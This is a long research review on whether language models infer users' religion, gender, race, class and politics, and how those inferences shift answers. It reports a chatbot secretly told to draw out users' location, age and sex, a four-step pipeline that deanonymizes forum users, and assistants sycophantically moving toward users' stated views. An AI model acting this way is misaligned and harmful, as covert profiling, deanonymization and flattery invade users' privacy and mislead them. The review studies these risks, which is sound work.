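There is less evidence on religion and moral values than on politics, age or gender. In the older Facebook research, a program could usually tell Christians from Muslims by the pages they liked. Lee and colleagues' high score on religious debates shows that text about religion reveals a person's party, which is different from inferring their religion from text about something else.

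Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on language models in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*. They turned the votes of 5,775 Debate.org users into statements such as "I disagree with the following: There is a god." Nine open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then predicted each user's votes on propositions held back from the models. On religious propositions, the models averaged a macro F1 of 0.50 with no information about the user, 0.63 with demographic details, 0.62 with earlier votes, and 0.66 with both. Combining the nine models' predictions by vote raised the last figure to 0.72. Religion was the most predictable of the 23 subjects, ahead of politics at 0.63 by the same method.

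Religious beliefs are thus correlated strongly enough for even small models to predict one from others. But the models were given a list of stated beliefs, not ordinary writing, and the demographic details could include the person's stated religion. Predicting that a self-described agnostic will reject a proposition about God is much easier than inferring from a recipe request that someone is Muslim.

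Without such information, a model's assumptions about religion can be erratic. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini names that indicated only a gender, it made most of the people Christian, including 86% of the women, and almost none Muslim, Hindu or Jewish. But it made 80% of the people Jewish when the names were meant to suggest a white person, and 46% Muslim when they were meant to suggest a black person. The people were invented, so the experiment can't measure accuracy, but it shows how much a single cue can change the model's assumptions.

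Studies of moral values mostly identify the values expressed in a text rather than those its writer holds. *EAVIT* (2025) works with arguments that annotators have labelled using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, which includes tradition and benevolence. Someone can argue for tradition in a debate without caring much about it. Most of the research that *Whose Values?* (2025) surveys also concerns values expressed in a text. One exception, from 2015, included the kind of check needed to infer a writer's own values, comparing values reconstructed from people's free-form answers with the results of a conventional questionnaire.

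Even an accurate test for religion would mislead if the religion were rare. Suppose 2% of writers belong to a religion, and a model correctly says yes for 90% of them (its sensitivity) and no for 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 10,000 writers, it correctly flags 180 of the 200 members. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 others. The share of flagged people who really are members is

180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 16%

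so the model is wrong about five times in six when it says yes. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but a program that always said no would be right 98% of the time. For nine in ten of its yeses to be right at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to be about 99.8%. A message may contain a cue that strong, such as a question about which prayers to say at a particular festival, but most do not.

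### From a profile to a name

A model that is allowed to decline can avoid many of these false alarms by answering only when the evidence is strong. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for the more ambitious task of identifying who wrote a set of anonymous posts. Its models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, are the newest in any of these studies.

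In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, costing $1 to $4 per profile. In another experiment, the agent tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. The researchers judged nine of its eleven answers correct, though they could not fully verify them.

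For larger searches, they built a process with four steps:

1. A language model extracts identifying details from someone's posts, such as occupation, interests and location.
2. A search program compares these details with a large pool of profiles and returns the closest candidates.
3. A more capable model reasons about the shortlist and picks a match, or none.
4. The system scores its confidence and discards matches below a threshold.

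An LLM-based system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. It found 45.1% of them at a threshold where 99% of its answers were right. A pre-LLM method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings, found 0.1%. People who write more are much easier to identify. In a test that matched users by their comments about films, at a threshold where 90% of answers were right, the system found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

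Matching an anonymous account to a named one makes it less necessary to infer the person's beliefs, because someone who hides their religion on a forum may have stated it under their own name elsewhere. These experiments do not measure how well models infer beliefs. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be higher than they would be for people who try to stay anonymous, since the Hacker News users had themselves publicly linked their accounts to their identities.

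They are less cautious about rare matches. They estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system could still find 9% of those people, with 90% of its answers right. To be right that often, the system would have to give false matches to no more than about one in a million people without a match. They tested 5,000 such people. Even with no false matches in a sample of that size, the true rate could be several in 10,000, which would make nearly all the system's answers wrong.

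### Why forum posts and chat histories give different results

The high scores above come mostly from forum posts and dating profiles, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models guess poorly from people's real chat histories. Part of the gap comes from how much people write about themselves. Reddit users choose communities that match their interests and tell strangers about their lives, often over hundreds of comments. Chatbot users may reveal much less, for example when they ask for a spreadsheet formula or paste in a colleague's email.

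Models score higher when the conversation is personal. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred details, and one of its top three guesses was right for 94.3%. Although people disclosed demographic and socioeconomic details less often, the model was more accurate on them (80.4%) than on mental health (74.6%). People often hedge about their symptoms, so the model had to interpret what they meant.

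A chatbot can also steer a conversation towards revealing subjects. Staab and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate a chatbot with secret instructions to discover where users lived, their age and their sex. The users were other copies of GPT-4 playing invented people, with instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Staab and colleagues call this similar to GPT-4's results on Reddit, but its accuracy for sex was 67.9% in conversation and 97.8% on Reddit.

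Some of the remaining differences in accuracy come from labels and baselines. Staab and colleagues' test uses labels supplied by human readers, which excludes people whose attributes the readers can't infer. Tests that use self-reported attributes include those people, which lowers the score. Baselines matter because 70% accuracy is better than a coin toss for gender, but for an attribute that 93% of people share, it is worse than guessing that everyone has it. Ranking these studies by their headline percentages would therefore show little about which models infer the most or which texts reveal the most.

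Most of the models are also old. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 date from 2023, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, and even the models Lermen and colleagues used came out in late 2025. Newer models may guess better. In Staab and colleagues' test, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer raised the share of Hacker News accounts it could match at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. But on the dating profiles, *Language Models Model Us* reports no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and a 2024 version of GPT-4, so the number of cues, rather than the model, may limit accuracy on short texts.

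## Whether models form these inferences when nobody asks

In the accuracy tests, researchers told models to guess things about the writer. Someone who asks a chatbot about cruises hasn't asked it to guess, and the model might answer without estimating anything about them. To find out whether it makes an estimate, researchers need to detect one without prompting it. Most of their methods, even the ones that look inside the model, involve asking for the estimate in some form.

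### Asking models who wrote a question

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) used 212 questions that give no clear clue to the writer's identity, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" They prompted 18 models to infer each writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, education and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. For each attribute, they report a response rate, which is the share of questions for which the model named a value instead of declining. They consider zero the right score.

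GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 named a value almost every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, rarely guessed gender or race but guessed education for over 95% of the questions. The models mostly guessed that the person asking was white, urban, well educated and well off, and most models also tended to guess male. In the paper's example, a model infers that a person asking what to know before a cruise is a woman, on the assumption that women plan their holidays ahead.

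However, the prompt gave step-by-step instructions for inferring these attributes, so a model may have inferred them only because it was told to. The response rate therefore measures how often models guess when asked. When Panda and colleagues told the models to abstain without evidence, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. A low rate doesn't show whether models infer these attributes unprompted either, because a model may make an estimate without stating it.

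Panda and colleagues also compared each model's ordinary answer to a question with the answers it gave when told that the writer was a man or a woman. On average, the ordinary answer was closer to the one for the gender the model had guessed. Where GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", the average distance was 0.93 to the answer for a man and 0.96 to the answer for a woman. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 0.01. An unprompted guess could produce this pattern, but so could a stereotype about the subject. If a model associates cybersecurity with men, telling it that the writer is a woman may lead it to add remarks about women in technology, making that answer less like the ordinary one.

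### Probes for user attributes

A probe reads a model's activations, so its results don't depend on what the model would say. To train the probes for their 2024 dashboard, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write about 13,900 conversations, with a model playing a user of a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They kept some of the conversations back for testing. The probes read the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta.

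They trained two kinds of probe. For a "reading" probe, they added the beginning of a sentence after the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the activation at the end of that added text. These probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. A "control" probe used the activation at the end of the user's own message and was right 91% to 96% of the time. Because the added text prompts the model to guess, the control probes' scores are better evidence of what the model infers when nobody asks.

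Steering with the control probes changed the chatbot's answers. *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) describes a user in Boston who asks how to get to Hawaii. The chatbot mentioned direct flights when the user's status was set to "middle", but wrote that there were none after the researchers shifted it to "low". This shows that pushing the chatbot's activations along the status direction can change its answers, but it doesn't show how active that direction is in an ordinary chat.

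Chen and colleagues also tested the dashboard with 19 people. After six turns of conversation, its readings were right 78% of the time, well below the probes' scores on invented users. The readings were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns, when the chatbot had seen less of the conversation.

### Reading the user or reading the words

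A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain more information about the writer than the text does. If A is the attribute, X the text and h(X) the activations, then

I(A; h(X)) ≤ I(A; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. If the text gives the attribute away and the activations preserve the words, a probe can score well even if the model has estimated nothing. Its score means little until someone checks how well a simple classifier does from the words alone.

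*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could predict user attributes in the conversations Chen and colleagues released. It predicted every attribute almost as well as the published probes did. When the word-based classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, because it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes its characters. The study concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model, and that testing for one requires data whose wording does not hint at the attribute.

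A model has nothing to infer from a text without cues, so researchers can instead test it by using the same words to describe different people. Viégas and Wattenberg compared "I have a Rolls Royce" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls Royce", and repeated this with car brands from Kia upwards. A probe that only detects words for expensive things would treat the two sentences alike. Viégas and Wattenberg count the result as evidence that the language model has an internal model of the user.

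Other probes may be detecting writing style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used 1,034 prompts in two versions, one with linguistic features typical of men's writing and the other of women's, signed with men's or women's names. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, a probe distinguished the two styles with up to 98.8% accuracy, but the gender of the name was much harder to detect. If the model formed a single estimate of the writer's gender, it ought to draw on the name, which most readers would consider the stronger clue. The first probe was probably detecting a way of writing, so calling it a gender probe would be misleading.

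### Training on statements and testing on hints

A stronger design trains the probe only on text in which people state their identity, then tests it on text in which they only hint at it. A classifier that only counts words would learn nothing about miso soup from statements like "I am Asian". If a mention of miso soup still shifts the probe's output, the model itself must represent that mention and the explicit statement along a similar direction.

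Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used this design on three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. A simulated user says hello, with or without stating an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and then asks for advice in six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items in a conversation are either all neutral, such as bread, or all stereotypically associated with a particular group. The probes were trained only on the greetings, with a "no information" class for those that stated no attribute, and reached 100% accuracy on them.

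Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 7.4% of the time in neutral conversations and 98.8% of the time in conversations about stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When the user asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture" after a conversation about stereotypically Asian items, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

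Stating an identity often kept the models from inferring a different one from stereotypes, but not always. Some simulated users stated one identity and then talked about things associated with another. Llama's probe mostly matched the stated identity except on gender, where it indicated the wrong one in up to 38.6% of conversations. Stereotypes affected Gemma more. For users who said they were white or non-binary, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe indicated the stereotyped group 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and the stated one 23.9% to 39.3%. Gemma's advice and stories also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

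The researchers then used the same probes to steer the models. They tracked surprisal, −log P(group), which is low when the model gives a group's name a high probability of coming next. Steering towards the stated identity made that group the least surprising one in more than 77% of conversations. When users had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and the models' advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The "no information" direction seems to have captured something other than the absence of a guess.

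These results are hard to explain by shared wording, but they have two other weaknesses. To take each reading, the researchers inserted the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, so the model was again completing a statement about the user. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Gemma and Llama also drifted towards "child" although nothing suggested a child was writing, so at least some of the readings were artefacts.

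In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) read the activation at the end of the prompt, without the inserted sentence. Their 2,500 training prompts state whether the user is male or female, Black or white, and rich or poor. Each also mentions someone who differs from the user, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probe has to learn which attribute belongs to whom. They studied Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. On the pair-sorting measure from the Facebook research, where chance is 0.5, the probes scored 0.99 or higher for the three larger models and 0.921 for OLMo.

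Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied these probes to users who mentioned only a name, a job or a preference. In Magistral, first names moved the gender reading in line with US Census records (0.989), and surnames did the same for race (0.984). Across 50 occupations, the gender reading followed the share of women in each job, with rank correlations from 0.785 to 0.866 in the three larger models. Wealth readings followed hourly wages less closely (0.396 to 0.701).

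Another test used 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, that 398 Americans had placed on scales of gender, race and class. GPT-OSS put 80.3% of pairs in the same order as people did for gender and race, and 68.3% for class, compared with 50% expected by chance. For music and clothes, its class ordering was barely better than chance. In OLMo, whose training text is public, the gender reading for an occupation had a correlation of 0.795 with the share of women among people described doing that job in the training text.

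The test prompts never state gender, race or wealth, so the results are good evidence that models connect indirect cues with stated identities. It is less clear that these connections are about the user, because older systems that assigned one fixed list of numbers to each word also placed "nurse" nearer to "woman" than to "man", and they had no user to make inferences about. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked that their probes could distinguish users from other people when the prompt stated the attributes, but their tests of jobs and hobbies used only first-person sentences. Comparing "I'm a nurse" with "my neighbour is a nurse" would show whether the probes respond to the user's job or just to the word "nurse".

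They also steered the models, but used questions that could only be answered by guessing, such as whether the user's first name is Luna or Max. A test of career advice came closer to ordinary use. They stored a user's sport in the chatbot's "memory" and asked it to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one. By their account, GPT-5 chose the male job 82.7% of the time for sports their probes associated with men, and 62.5% of the time for sports the probes associated with women. (Elsewhere they label the same figures as shares of stereotypical advice, which would mean that GPT-5 chose the female job 62.5% of the time for the second group, making the gap larger.) Yet GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". They couldn't probe GPT-5, so the idea that it inferred a gender from the sport rests on their findings in open models.

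### Tools that answer in words

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) replaced it with a second language model, called a decoder, which receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them in English, a task they call LatentQA. The decoder is trained on activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know, for example because they gave the first model a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate.

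Anthropic describes a broader version called an activation oracle. It is also trained to answer yes-or-no questions about texts and to recover the words before or after a given activation. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests of hidden knowledge and behaviour, such as naming a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never state.

This flexibility makes the answers harder to trust. In Anthropic's example, a model has encoded several facts about a user but has not combined them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might combine them itself and report "Irish" as the model's belief. A linear probe is less able to do this because it can only take a weighted sum of the model's activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a partial remedy: reducing each activation to a small set of concepts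 that people can inspect before the decoder answers. A researcher could then see which concepts an answer was based on, although the decoder could still combine them itself.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer (AV), receives a single activation h and writes a description z. The second, the activation reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. They train the pair together to reduce the average squared error:

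L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

They report success as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The 20% to 40% that the reconstructions missed could include a faint trace of a user's religion, so a description that doesn't mention religion is weak evidence that the activation contains nothing about it.

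The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. So that the verbalizer would start out writing plain English, the researchers first trained it on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in a text. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests of whether NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 described information they expected the activations to contain, including user traits such as gender or occupation that a reader could infer from the context. The descriptions did include such traits, and results on the five tests improved with training. But the researchers note that a language model given the whole text would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that NLA descriptions become more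 informative, but are weaker evidence about whether the target model had made the inference itself.

The descriptions also contain false statements, at a rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "substantial" and that stayed roughly flat during training. Most errors were related to the text's real subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions, such as the references to Russian that appeared before an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian.

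These rules of thumb come from statements that researchers could check against the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the same kind of error could affect statements about a model's reasoning, which are harder to check. "The user is Muslim" is such a statement if the user never mentioned a religion. Repetition would help less here, because a verbalizer that associates fasting with Islam could make the same guess at every word. NLAs have one advantage over oracles, since they are not given a question that could suggest religion.

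### From invented users to real chats

The invented users in these studies supply far more cues than most people do, such as six consecutive questions about one group's stereotypical foods and hobbies. Probes do much worse on real conversations. For their 2026 study of topics, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two collections of real chats with known participants, and kept each participant's chats together so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a person. The probes for Gemma and Llama beat simple baselines in some later layers for nearly all the data, but their macro F1 reached only about 0.4 when they had to distinguish all the groups.

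Scarce data explains some of this. Few participants were Muslim, Black or widowed, and a probe that fails on rare groups gets a low macro F1. Still, the contrast with scores above 0.9 on invented users supports the objection that synthetic dialogues overstate how clearly models represent the people they talk to. These results are also some of the only evidence on belief. Most studies of user models cover gender, age, race and class, though Tam describes a partisan direction for politics.

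A probe can also score low because the model's inferences are often wrong. Suppose a model makes a definite inference about every user's gender and is right 61% of the time. A probe that read those inferences perfectly would match the users' real gender only 61% of the time, and researchers who scored it against real gender would conclude that the model barely represents gender. Probes trained on users' true attributes can't distinguish a model that makes no inference from one that often makes a wrong one.

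In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce measure what a model assumes about a user instead of what is true. They define a "revealed belief" as the attribute that the model's answers to follow-up requests take for granted. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that they live in Japan. Choi and colleagues average over several answers and take the most likely value.

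They then trained LatentQA decoders for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. To make the training data, they paired everyday questions with hidden notes about the user, such as how often that person exercises, and kept only cases where the model's answer reflected the note. The decoder received activations from the user's question but not from the note, so it couldn't copy the answer.

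To study real conversations, Choi and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of chats by people who had also answered a survey about themselves. Measuring the model's assumptions about users was difficult because the follow-up requests could create those assumptions. For example, when Llama was asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. The researchers found only two requests that worked, a Wikipedia-style fact box and an obituary, and only for gender in the smaller model. They kept the chats in which both requests gave the same gender.

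The decoder matched users' real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' real gender. The decoder read the user's last message, before anyone asked for an obituary. This is the best evidence from real chats that a model's activations predict an assumption it will make later.

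The evidence is still modest. If the model wrote "male" in 70% of the obituaries, a decoder that always answered "male" would score 70%. The decoder might also be combining cues that the model hadn't yet combined, as in the Irish example. For the larger Llama, the decoder matched real gender only 47% of the time, although direct questions did even worse. A coin toss would do about as well as the decoder in a sample of mostly men and women.

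Choi and colleagues tested whether their decoders read something the model uses by altering activations until the decoder's answer changed, then checking whether the model's behaviour changed too. It usually did with a decoder that read every layer. With one that read a single middle layer, the behaviour changed much less, although the two decoders had been about equally good at reading attributes. Choi and colleagues also increased the activity of small sets of neurons, such as 14 connected with France, and both decoders tracked the resulting change in the model.

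All these interventions used invented users who described themselves in stereotypes, and the neuron experiments measured the effect by having the model fill in a fact box. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same device to trace user inferences through a network and calls its data "relatively contrived" because the method requires the model to state an attribute outright. Researchers have shown that strong cues can activate representations that influence answers about identity, but not that the weaker cues in ordinary chats do the same while a model answers an unrelated question.

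### What would settle the question

A decisive test would use real chats in which users never state their attributes but researchers already know them. The researchers would first train a probe on explicit statements of those attributes, then apply it unchanged to the model's activations as it answers each user's actual request, with no added sentence about the user. To separate the effect of users' attributes from that of the topic, they would compare users from different groups who asked about the same things.

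Two results together would show that models make these inferences unprompted. First, the probe's readings would have to predict the model's later assumptions, including wrong ones, better than a classifier that saw only the words and topics. Second, shifting the readings by an amount typical of real chats would have to change the model's answers to questions that don't mention identity. If the probe predicted no better than the classifier but still recognised users who stated their religion or gender, ordinary cues would probably be too weak to produce the effects found with invented users.

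## How much answers change with who is writing

Most users will care what a model infers about them only if it changes the answers they get. Researchers can test whether it does by comparing the model's answers to different people, without looking inside the model. A statistically significant difference, meaning one larger than chance alone would usually produce, can still be too small to matter.

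The tests also differ in the information about the user that they give the model. Some supply only subtle cues, such as a dialect or an earlier chat about another topic. In others the user states an opinion, so the model can echo it without inferring anything. Only the tests with subtle cues provide direct evidence about silent inference.

### Medicine, law, benefits, politics and pay

Kearney and colleagues mostly used subtle cues. They took 8,011 conversations by 1,396 people from PRISM, the collection of chats linked to a survey. The conversations averaged 3.4 turns. Some participants talked about whatever they liked, and others about their values or something controversial, so some may have stated opinions outright. Kearney and colleagues placed every conversation before each of 534 questions, as if the same person then asked it. They gave these prompts, more than four million per model,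 to Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

One question was whether someone who has had a headache for two days should see a doctor. Another was what starting salary to request for a marketing job in Austin. The models had to answer with "Yes", "No" or a dollar figure. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability of each answer so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer.

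They calculated two measures, sensitivity and bias. Sensitivity is the percentage of questions on which the answers for one group differ significantly from those for a reference group, such as white users or men. Bias is the average difference across all the questions on a subject, for example in how strongly the model recommends medical care. If a model recommends a doctor to women more often than to men for headaches but less often for fevers, it may have high sensitivity and no bias.

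Both models were highly sensitive to whether a user was Black or white and female or male, in some subjects on over half of the questions. For non-binary users, the figure was around 10% to 20%. These percentages overstate the effect. At the threshold Kearney and colleagues used (p < 0.05), about 5% of questions would count as sensitive even if identity made no difference. For medicine and law, they also picked the version of each question on which the model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

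The biases did not consistently favour one group:

| Subject | Main differences |
|---|---|
| Salary | Lower suggestions for non-white users than for white users; Llama 3 suggested more to women than to men |
| Medicine | Both models tended to recommend care more to non-white users, except those of mixed ethnicity; Qwen3 recommended it less to non-binary users |
| Law | Llama 3 favoured women and non-binary users; Qwen3 favoured Black users over white users |
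| Benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified |
| Political facts | More liberal answers for Hispanic, female and non-binary users; more conservative answers for Black users |

Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor for the same symptoms. They also got more conservative answers on political facts and lower salary suggestions. The two models tended to favour the same groups in medicine (a correlation of 0.68) and on political facts (0.81), but opposite ones in law (−0.52). A single set of stereotypes shared by both models therefore can't explain all the differences.

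Kearney and colleagues list religion, age and region among the attributes the models were particularly sensitive to. For some groups defined by these attributes, answers differed on at least half of the questions in a subject. But their analysis of religion adjusted only for the type of conversation, not for age, gender, ethnicity or region. A difference between the answers given to Muslims and to people with no religion could therefore come from where the two groups live.

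### Why a small gap can be significant

The largest average salary gap was just over $400, or 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. An example shows how a gap this small can be significant. Suppose a model's suggestions for one job vary between conversations with a standard deviation of $6,000, and one group's average is $300 lower than another's. With n conversations in each group, the standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance, is

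SE = 6,000 × √(2/n)

With 100 conversations per group, the standard error is about $850, too large to distinguish a real $300 gap from noise. With 4,000 per group, it falls to about $134. Chance alone would then produce a gap of $300 or more only about 2.5% of the time, so the same $300 gap is now statistically significant. Even so, a randomly chosen person from the favoured group would get a higher suggestion than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about 51% of the time.

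The yes-or-no biases look similarly small. For gender and ethnicity, the scales on the published plots run only to about 0.1 in log odds. A shift of 0.1 would turn a 50% chance of "Yes" into 52.5%. These are averages, so larger shifts on individual questions may cancel out. Even a shift of one or two percentage points could affect many people if millions ask the same question, although none of them could notice it. Neplenbroek and colleagues also found differences that were often significant but limited in size.

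### Names and dialects

Earlier studies changed one cue at a time. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether the company's models treat users differently because of their names, which ChatGPT can remember between chats. They took the opening messages of real chats, generated new replies as if the user had a different name, and used a language model to compare the replies.

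They found no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality by gender or race. They also looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Gender stereotypes of this kind appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies to randomly chosen English messages. These stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks, and appeared in more than 2% of pairs when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Across four models, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

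Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that these reassuring results apply only to names, not to bias that a message's topic or style might trigger. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found no significant differences between names. But conversation histories often lowered scores for white personas and raised them for Black ones, while stating the persona's race had the opposite effect on two of the tests. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and found that they led to inconsistent conclusions, so a model that passes a bias test with one kind of cue may fail with another.

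Dialect can have a much larger effect than a name. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that models associated African American English with negative traits even when the same models described African Americans positively. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. When given a criminal defendant's tweets, the models were also more likely to choose a harsher sentence if the tweets were in this dialect.

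Newer models still react to dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about matching texts in standard American English and African American English. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the dialect version professional in tone, 31 points less likely to call its writer hireable, and 18 points less likely to call its writer intelligent. Changing only a name shifted average ratings by less than 8 points, and on hireability the models favoured minority names. The gap in professional tone may partly reflect a judgement about formality, but that explains the gap in intelligence less well. The dialect figures come from only 15 pairs of self-introductions.

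Training can reduce this bias without removing it. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained models to treat matching tweets alike. This narrowed the gap for some traits when a model rated each tweet separately, but the improvement did not hold consistently when the model was given both versions together.

In these dialect studies, the models judged writers instead of replying to them. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, came closer to ordinary use. They asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts they stated that the user was Black, Singaporean or white, and in others they wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

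When users said they were Black, the models refused more often and their answers were less similar to the original Wikipedia text. When the instructions were in dialect, refusals fell almost to zero and answers were slightly closer to Wikipedia than with standard English, but the content was more negative. So dialect does not always make answers less helpful. However, the dialect instructions were exaggerated, and they included a request for help that the standard English version lacked, so that request may account for some of the effect.

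### When users state their opinions

The main complication with beliefs is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to follow a stated opinion without estimating anything else about the person.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, measured this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. Over seven turns, a simulated user chatted and openly revealed a view on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or pineapple on pizza. The user then asked a question about the same subject and pressed twice for a direct answer, producing 22,500 answers. Two language models scored each answer's position from 0 to 10, or counted it as a refusal if it took no position.

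On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. Users ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal in five steps. The third column shows how far an assistant's position moved towards the user's for each step along that range.

| Assistant | Refused to take a position | Shift per step | Answers behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 649 |
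| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 135 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | – | 0 |

GPT-5.5's average position ranged from 4.8 for strongly conservative users to 8.4 for strongly liberal ones. The estimates for the other models are based on the few answers in which they took a position. Only GPT-5.5's shift stays above zero under the most unfavourable assumptions about what the models would have said had they not refused. Refusals can also depend on the user's views. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but refused 97% of the time with everyone else.

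Most assistants did not adjust their answers on settled questions. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each shifted their average position by less than 0.2 points between the strongest sceptics and the users who most firmly accepted the evidence. All six assistants condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. But every assistant moved towards the user's opinion on pineapple pizza, so they can adapt when little is at stake.

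Grok was the main exception on climate change. It averaged 6.8 with strong sceptics and 8.4 with users who strongly accepted the evidence. But it averaged 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing, so something about the earlier conversation lowered its score even for people who agreed with the science. On abortion, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users in February 2026, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 in July.

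One part of the experiment came closer to testing silent inference. After the abortion questions, the user asked about gun control for the first time. Only Grok's answers followed the user's view on abortion. This does not show that Grok inferred the user's wider politics unprompted, because the user had just asked it to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal.

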